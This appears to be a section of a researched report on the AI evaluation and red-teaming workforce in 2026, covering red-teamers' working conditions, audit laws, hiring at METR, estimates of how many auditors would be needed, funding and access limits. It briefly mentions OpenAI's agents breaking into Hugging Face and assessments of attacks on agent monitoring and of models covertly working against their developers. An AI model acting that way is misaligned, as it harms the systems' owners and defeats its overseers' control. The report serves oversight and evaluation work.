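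The division of labour between people and agents may not last. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If a two-year training programme is planned around what agents can't do, agents will probably be able to do some of those things by the time it ends.

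### Red-teamers and their working conditions

Red-teamers have less job security than other workers in the field. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) describe four groups of them in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. Companies employ some experts, such as security analysts and doctors, or contract with them directly. Outsourcing firms supply others, who are paid by the hour or task. Gig workers find small red-teaming jobs on platforms such as Prolific, often with little expertise at first, and volunteers work unpaid.

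Agents threaten these groups to different degrees. Some gig workers write variations on known attacks, which a model can do in bulk. Zhang and colleagues think people remain necessary where the harm depends on context, such as a community's norms or local politics. They cite automated social media moderation, which removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Those systems were much weaker than today's, so their failures don't show that a current model would make the same mistakes. The lack of a standard measure of success in red-teaming is a more lasting problem, because it makes it hard to know whether an automated attacker has missed anything important.

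They want companies to use automation to make red-teamers better at their job. For example, an expert could write one attack and have a model produce many versions of it. New recruits could train on examples that start mild and gradually become more disturbing. Other tools could turn realistic images into drawings, so that people can identify harmful material without seeing it in full detail. These are proposals, and some come from the group's earlier research with content workers.

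Red-teaming can be distressing. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues emphasise that red-teamers view harmful material, as moderators do, and also help to create it, for instance by adopting the language of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist content. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

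Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect red-teamers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave a simulated learner electric shocks when she answered questions wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text, a setup closer to most red-teaming.

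It is unclear how common serious distress is among red-teamers. Those Anthropic surveyed felt positive about their tasks, but those in some interviews and press accounts did not. The strain probably falls mainly on people who test for violence, abuse and hatred, since testing whether a model can find software flaws is unlikely to be distressing.

Many red-teamers aren't full-time employees of the companies whose models they test, so they may lack benefits that cover mental health care. Companies also encourage or require them to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality is a particular problem early in a career, because a contractor who can't describe their best work has little to show the next employer, and AI safety employers rely heavily on references from people they trust.

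All of this could drive people out before they become experienced. Zhang and colleagues say that automating content moderation pressured moderators to work faster without more support, and that this contributed to high turnover and lawsuits. They fear the same for red-teaming. More than half of the Chinese red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had done the work for less than a year, which could reflect turnover or how new the job is. A company could measure turnover, and whether contract work affects it, by recording when its red-teamers leave and whether they were employees or contractors.

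Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should treat psychological harm as a workplace hazard and take responsibility for preventing it. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teaming already recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Permanent contracts would probably do more to retain red-teamers, because they would come with health benefits and a manager who could vouch for their confidential work. They would also give the employer a reason to invest in training, which it doesn't have when a contractor may be gone in a month.

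## July to December 2026: audit laws and the hiring of independent evaluators

Demand for independent AI evaluators rose sharply in the second half of 2026, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. CNBC (2026) reported in October that these evaluators had been getting fairly little attention two months earlier. By mid-November, Illinois had passed an audit law, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. By then METR had about $71 million in new commitments but said it couldn't find enough people to hire.

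### What the laws and pledges require

Most American plans for outside checks rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit AI developers. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) traces the state proposals to a California bill that failed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in 2025, lost its compulsory audit before the governor signed it. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026.

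The table combines details from Irwin, CNBC and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois law | Outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Massachusetts, part of the Mass Wins Act | Yearly compliance audits, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months | In conference in the state legislature in mid-November |
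| Two California laws | Standards for IVOs and a state register of AI auditors | Signed in September |
| White House accord | Encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, presented in late September |
| FRONTIER Act, in Congress | Independent audits of how the largest developers monitor and reduce risk | Introduced in July, not law in early December |
| Bill planned by Representatives Jacobs and Beyer | IVOs, with the government doing some of the work until there are enough of them | No published text in mid-November |

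Irwin thought the FRONTIER Act was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when any pending bill will lapse. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs. California Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to let evaluators work inside their organizations.

Of the measures that have passed, only the Illinois law seems to require a company to be audited. The audit compares the company's conduct with its own written promises, which is close to what corporate auditors and assurance firms already do. The Massachusetts bill would create far more work for people who can test models for dangerous capabilities. Irwin's claim that there are too few skilled people is about staffing a system that demanding, so it is partly a prediction about a law that may not pass.

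The companies' pledges created work sooner. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. Anthropic then said it would give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic is also bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and paying for their work. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

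Six people is a large commitment for METR. If they all work at Anthropic full-time, they make up more than a tenth of METR's staff, and sending six to each of five developers would require 30 people.

### Hiring at METR and Vals AI

METR raised money so quickly that its budget was no longer the obvious limit on its work. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

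Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that summer that the main limit was people. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that she would ideally make the team many times larger and could raise the money, but that there was too little talent to hire. Business Standard's account gives a staff of about 35 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. By October METR's website listed fewer than 50 full-time staff, an increase of at most about 14 since the interview.

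This is the best evidence so far that a shortage of people limits a major evaluator. METR had money, offered high pay and still wanted more staff than it could find. But its top salary was the same $503,000 as in March, so METR had apparently not raised its maximum offer as the shortage got worse. It may have decided that AI companies would outbid it anyway, or that the people it wanted weren't choosing on salary. A few months is also a short time to hire experienced researchers, who may have to give notice or finish a project first.

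METR's $71 million would also support a large team only briefly. The fundraising target of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that designs standards for AI audits, gives a rough guide to costs. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's money would pay for about 150 person-years, enough for 50 people for three years or 150 people for one. A team many times METR's present size would need donors to give as much again every year.

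Some of METR's recruits come from the companies it evaluates. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names another recruit, Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. These recruits can start difficult work almost immediately. But each move takes an experienced researcher away from a developer, so outside evaluation gains more than the field as a whole.

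Vals AI found hiring much easier. The company, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in ten months of 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. A small start-up would probably have struggled to grow that fast if all evaluation staff were scarce. Vals AI may have a larger pool of candidates, because its benchmarks require engineers and people who know the industry, while METR needs people who can judge whether a model could escape human control. As a for-profit company, Vals AI can presumably also offer shares.

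### How many auditors would strict laws need?

The Massachusetts bill makes it possible to estimate the demand for evaluators from the amount of testing, which is a better basis than the industry's revenue. The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- The rules cover five developers. METR's 2026 assessment of frontier risks involved four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
- Each developer has three evaluations a year, the rate in the Massachusetts bill.
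- Each evaluation covers four threats. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that AVERI published at its launch in January, sorts risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An evaluation limited to catastrophic risks might divide them differently.
- Each threat needs twelve auditors, as Stein and colleagues assumed.
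- The auditors take one month, which is a guess.

The total is then

5 × 3 × 4 × 12 × 1 = 720 person-months a year,

or 60 FTEs. If the auditors need three months for each threat, the total is 2,160 person-months, or 180 FTEs.

Recent assessments give some idea of whether twelve person-months per threat is reasonable. METR's list of its own work includes two short exercises in which staff tried to defeat companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing of METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI.

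| Assessment in 2026 | Staff and time | Person-months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on Anthropic's agent monitoring | One person for three weeks | 0.7 |
| Attacks on OpenAI's agent monitoring | Two people for three weeks | 1.4 |
| Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | 6.3 |
| Assumption in the estimate | Twelve people for one month | 12 |
| Whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | 24 |

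The assumed amount of work per assessment falls between those of the two larger projects. At the estimate's 60 threat assessments a year, the field would need about 32 FTEs if each took as much work as METR's 11-week project, and 120 if each took as much as Apollo's. The two short exercises tested only one safeguard each, so they are a poor guide to the work needed to assess a whole threat.

Organisations would need more people than this, because auditors don't spend the whole year on audits. If they spent half of it on holidays, training and developing new methods, 60 FTEs of auditing would take 120 people. If all five developers' evaluations were due in the same month, the work would occupy 240 auditors at once, though a regulator could avoid this by staggering the dates. The yearly compliance audits would add to these numbers.

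### Who could fill the posts

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists increasing the number of audit providers quickly without losing quality among its most urgent challenges. Irwin writes that training people for the work may take longer than many realise, and that even advocates of outside audits are raising the alarm. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told her that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. Frazier teaches some of the skills this work requires and AVERI promotes the work, so neither is a neutral source.

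Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, thinks the problem is easier to solve if no one person has to know everything. He told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from an audit firm, a penetration-testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations form consortia or subcontract parts of the work. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, which also implies mixed teams.

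The next table applies Brundage's idea to the estimate. The division of a twelve-person team is a rough judgement, and a real team's makeup would depend on the threat.

| Role | People per team | Posts if 60 FTEs | Posts if 180 FTEs | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior evaluators | 3 | 15 | 45 | AI companies, non-profit evaluators, government institutes |
| Junior evaluators | 4 | 20 | 60 | Fellowships and doctoral programmes |
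| Security testers | 2 | 10 | 30 | Penetration-testing firms |
| Governance auditors | 2 | 10 | 30 | Accounting and assurance firms |
| Subject specialist | 1 | 5 | 15 | Universities |

A third of the posts would go to junior evaluators. If one of the two security testers and one of the two governance auditors on each team were also junior, the share would rise to half, or 30 of the 60 posts and 90 of the 180. Fellowship programs alone expect to produce at least 2,000 graduates in 2026, so even 60 junior evaluators would be about 3% of that year's graduates.

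The senior posts would be much harder to fill. The larger estimate requires 45 senior evaluators, which is close to the whole staff of METR. They would have to lead the evaluations and check the juniors' work, and other AI safety employers already report a shortage of people who can do that checking. Brundage's teams would need fewer evaluators, because accountants and penetration testers could take on a third of the work, but they would still need someone who can tell whether the different parts of an audit together support a sound conclusion.

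More hiring couldn't deliver the most thorough audits straight away either. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, and calls for research and pilot projects to change this. Until then, additional staff could carry out more audits at the lower levels, but those audits couldn't establish with certainty that a company was telling the truth.

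The paper also proposes accrediting auditors, with certificates at several levels and endorsements for particular specialities. A basic certificate in running tests could help a junior without good references, provided it tested practical skill. But accreditation might also add to small evaluators' expenses. To protect independence, the paper proposes cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Benton expected to join METR soon after leaving Anthropic, and a required one-year wait would have delayed him or kept him away from Anthropic's models. Such a rule would make audits more credible, but it would also restrict hiring from AI companies, the best source of senior evaluators.

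### Who pays?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gives a different explanation for the field's small size. He told CNBC that the problem is to some degree money, since evaluators need a business model that can support them. At AVERI's cost per person, 60 auditors would cost about $28 million a year and 180 about $84 million. Raising these amounts is feasible, since donors committed nearly that much to METR alone in six months. Finding a steady source of money that doesn't compromise the auditors' independence is harder. When AVERI launched, it had raised only $7.5 million of its $13 million goal.

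METR depends on donations. It says its supporters include several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. Donations protect its independence, but they can fall as quickly as they rose. A researcher with a secure job at an AI company might reasonably hesitate to join an evaluator that could run short of money in three years. Longer grants might therefore ease METR's hiring problem as well as steady its finances.

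If AI companies pay for audits, the money should be steadier, but auditors then have a reason to please the companies. Venkatasubramanian asks whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, as it would license IVOs under some proposals. Scholl concludes that a market of paid auditors will favour speed and low cost over safety.

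If Scholl is right, a law that requires many audits might create few good jobs for evaluators. The cheapest way to comply would be to hire people who can complete a checklist, and a firm that spent three months on elicitation would lose customers to one that spent a week. Training more evaluators wouldn't help much, because the firms winning the contracts wouldn't want them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a milder version of this point to Jefferson Public Radio, warning that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement.

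Companies and governments could avoid some of this by paying into a common fund that chooses the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, recommends such a fund, and Anthropic says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed as open issues who would license auditors and who would pay them.

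### Access and independence

Even a well-staffed evaluator depends on the access a developer grants. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors give them much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

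In many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. This could make it harder for evaluators to assign junior staff, since a company worried about leaks will probably prefer people with a track record. An evaluator might then have plenty of trained juniors but be unable to put them on the assessment.

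The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how limits on access and limits on staff can be hard to tell apart. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit carried it out. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More investigators would probably have produced a better report, but so would more time on site, which only OpenAI could provide.

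Anthropic limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen this evidence and could use it to reach its conclusions, but the redactions stopped outsiders from checking the evaluation. Similarly, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

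Evaluators depend on companies for access, which may also affect what they are willing to say. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Employees may be cautious too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, no matter how many evaluators there are.

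Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement. METR's donors include funds linked to the movement. If governments decide that those ties disqualify evaluators, fewer evaluators will be acceptable even if the number of capable ones doesn't fall. Accounting firms and universities might then be useful to an audit team partly because they have different backers.

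Another possibility is that enough people have the skills but work for the developers. According to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, AI companies employ most of the people who can carry out expert evaluations or red-teaming at scale. Kahn adds that people with the right mix of technical and governance knowledge often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. METR's recruits from Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit this explanation. If it is correct, outside evaluators could grow faster by offering better pay, longer contracts or a stronger sense of purpose than by waiting for new courses to produce graduates. They could also borrow staff from developers, but those staff could hardly audit their own employer or its rivals without a conflict of interest.

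### Red-teaming by the public

Kennedy and colleagues propose getting around this concentration of expertise by inviting the public to help. Under their plan, a public body and a non-profit would run large red-teaming exercises on models or applications that developers submit. They think company teams are too uniform to notice every kind of harm and tend to use the developer's own definitions of harm. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that several of them work for, helped run three pilots in late 2024.

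| Pilot | Who took part | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US national exercise, online | 457 people enrolled; any US resident aged 18 or over could join | Three language models, used for meal planning, travel advice, and film and television information |
| CAMLIS security conference, in person | Two teams chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the national exercise | Office software from four developers |
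| Singapore challenge, online and in person | Participants from nine countries | Cultural bias in nine languages |

In the national exercise, participants tried to make the meal planner give harmful advice, the travel system make mistakes and the film guide reveal spoilers. At the conference, the teams looked for failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's guide to generative AI risks was useful for red-teaming. The Singapore challenge produced data for building new tests, and the country's government was following up on the weaknesses found.

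The pilots show that a public body can recruit hundreds of people quickly, and that a wider group can help with harms that depend on language and culture. For example, a team of engineers in San Francisco would struggle to judge whether a joke in Tamil was insulting. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that most countries and regions developing AI could run such exercises. They don't compare the participants' findings with those of a professional team testing the same models, a comparison that would show how much the public added.

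Public red-teaming is a poor substitute for the evaluations that the Massachusetts bill would require. It is safe to let anyone test whether a model will reveal the end of a film, but not whether it will give instructions for a biological weapon. Developers also won't give the public access to unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, which would let more outsiders examine public models without fear of being sued. The most sensitive tests would still need a small group that both the developer and the government trust.

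The exercises could be more valuable as a way to find talent. The national exercise admitted almost anyone, scored everyone on the same practical task and sent some of the best on to harder work. This gives people who have never had a well-known mentor a chance, and it takes much less senior staff time than a fellowship or a work trial. Humane Intelligence could check how well this works by counting how many of the top 30 now work in red-teaming and comparing them with the people who narrowly missed the cut.
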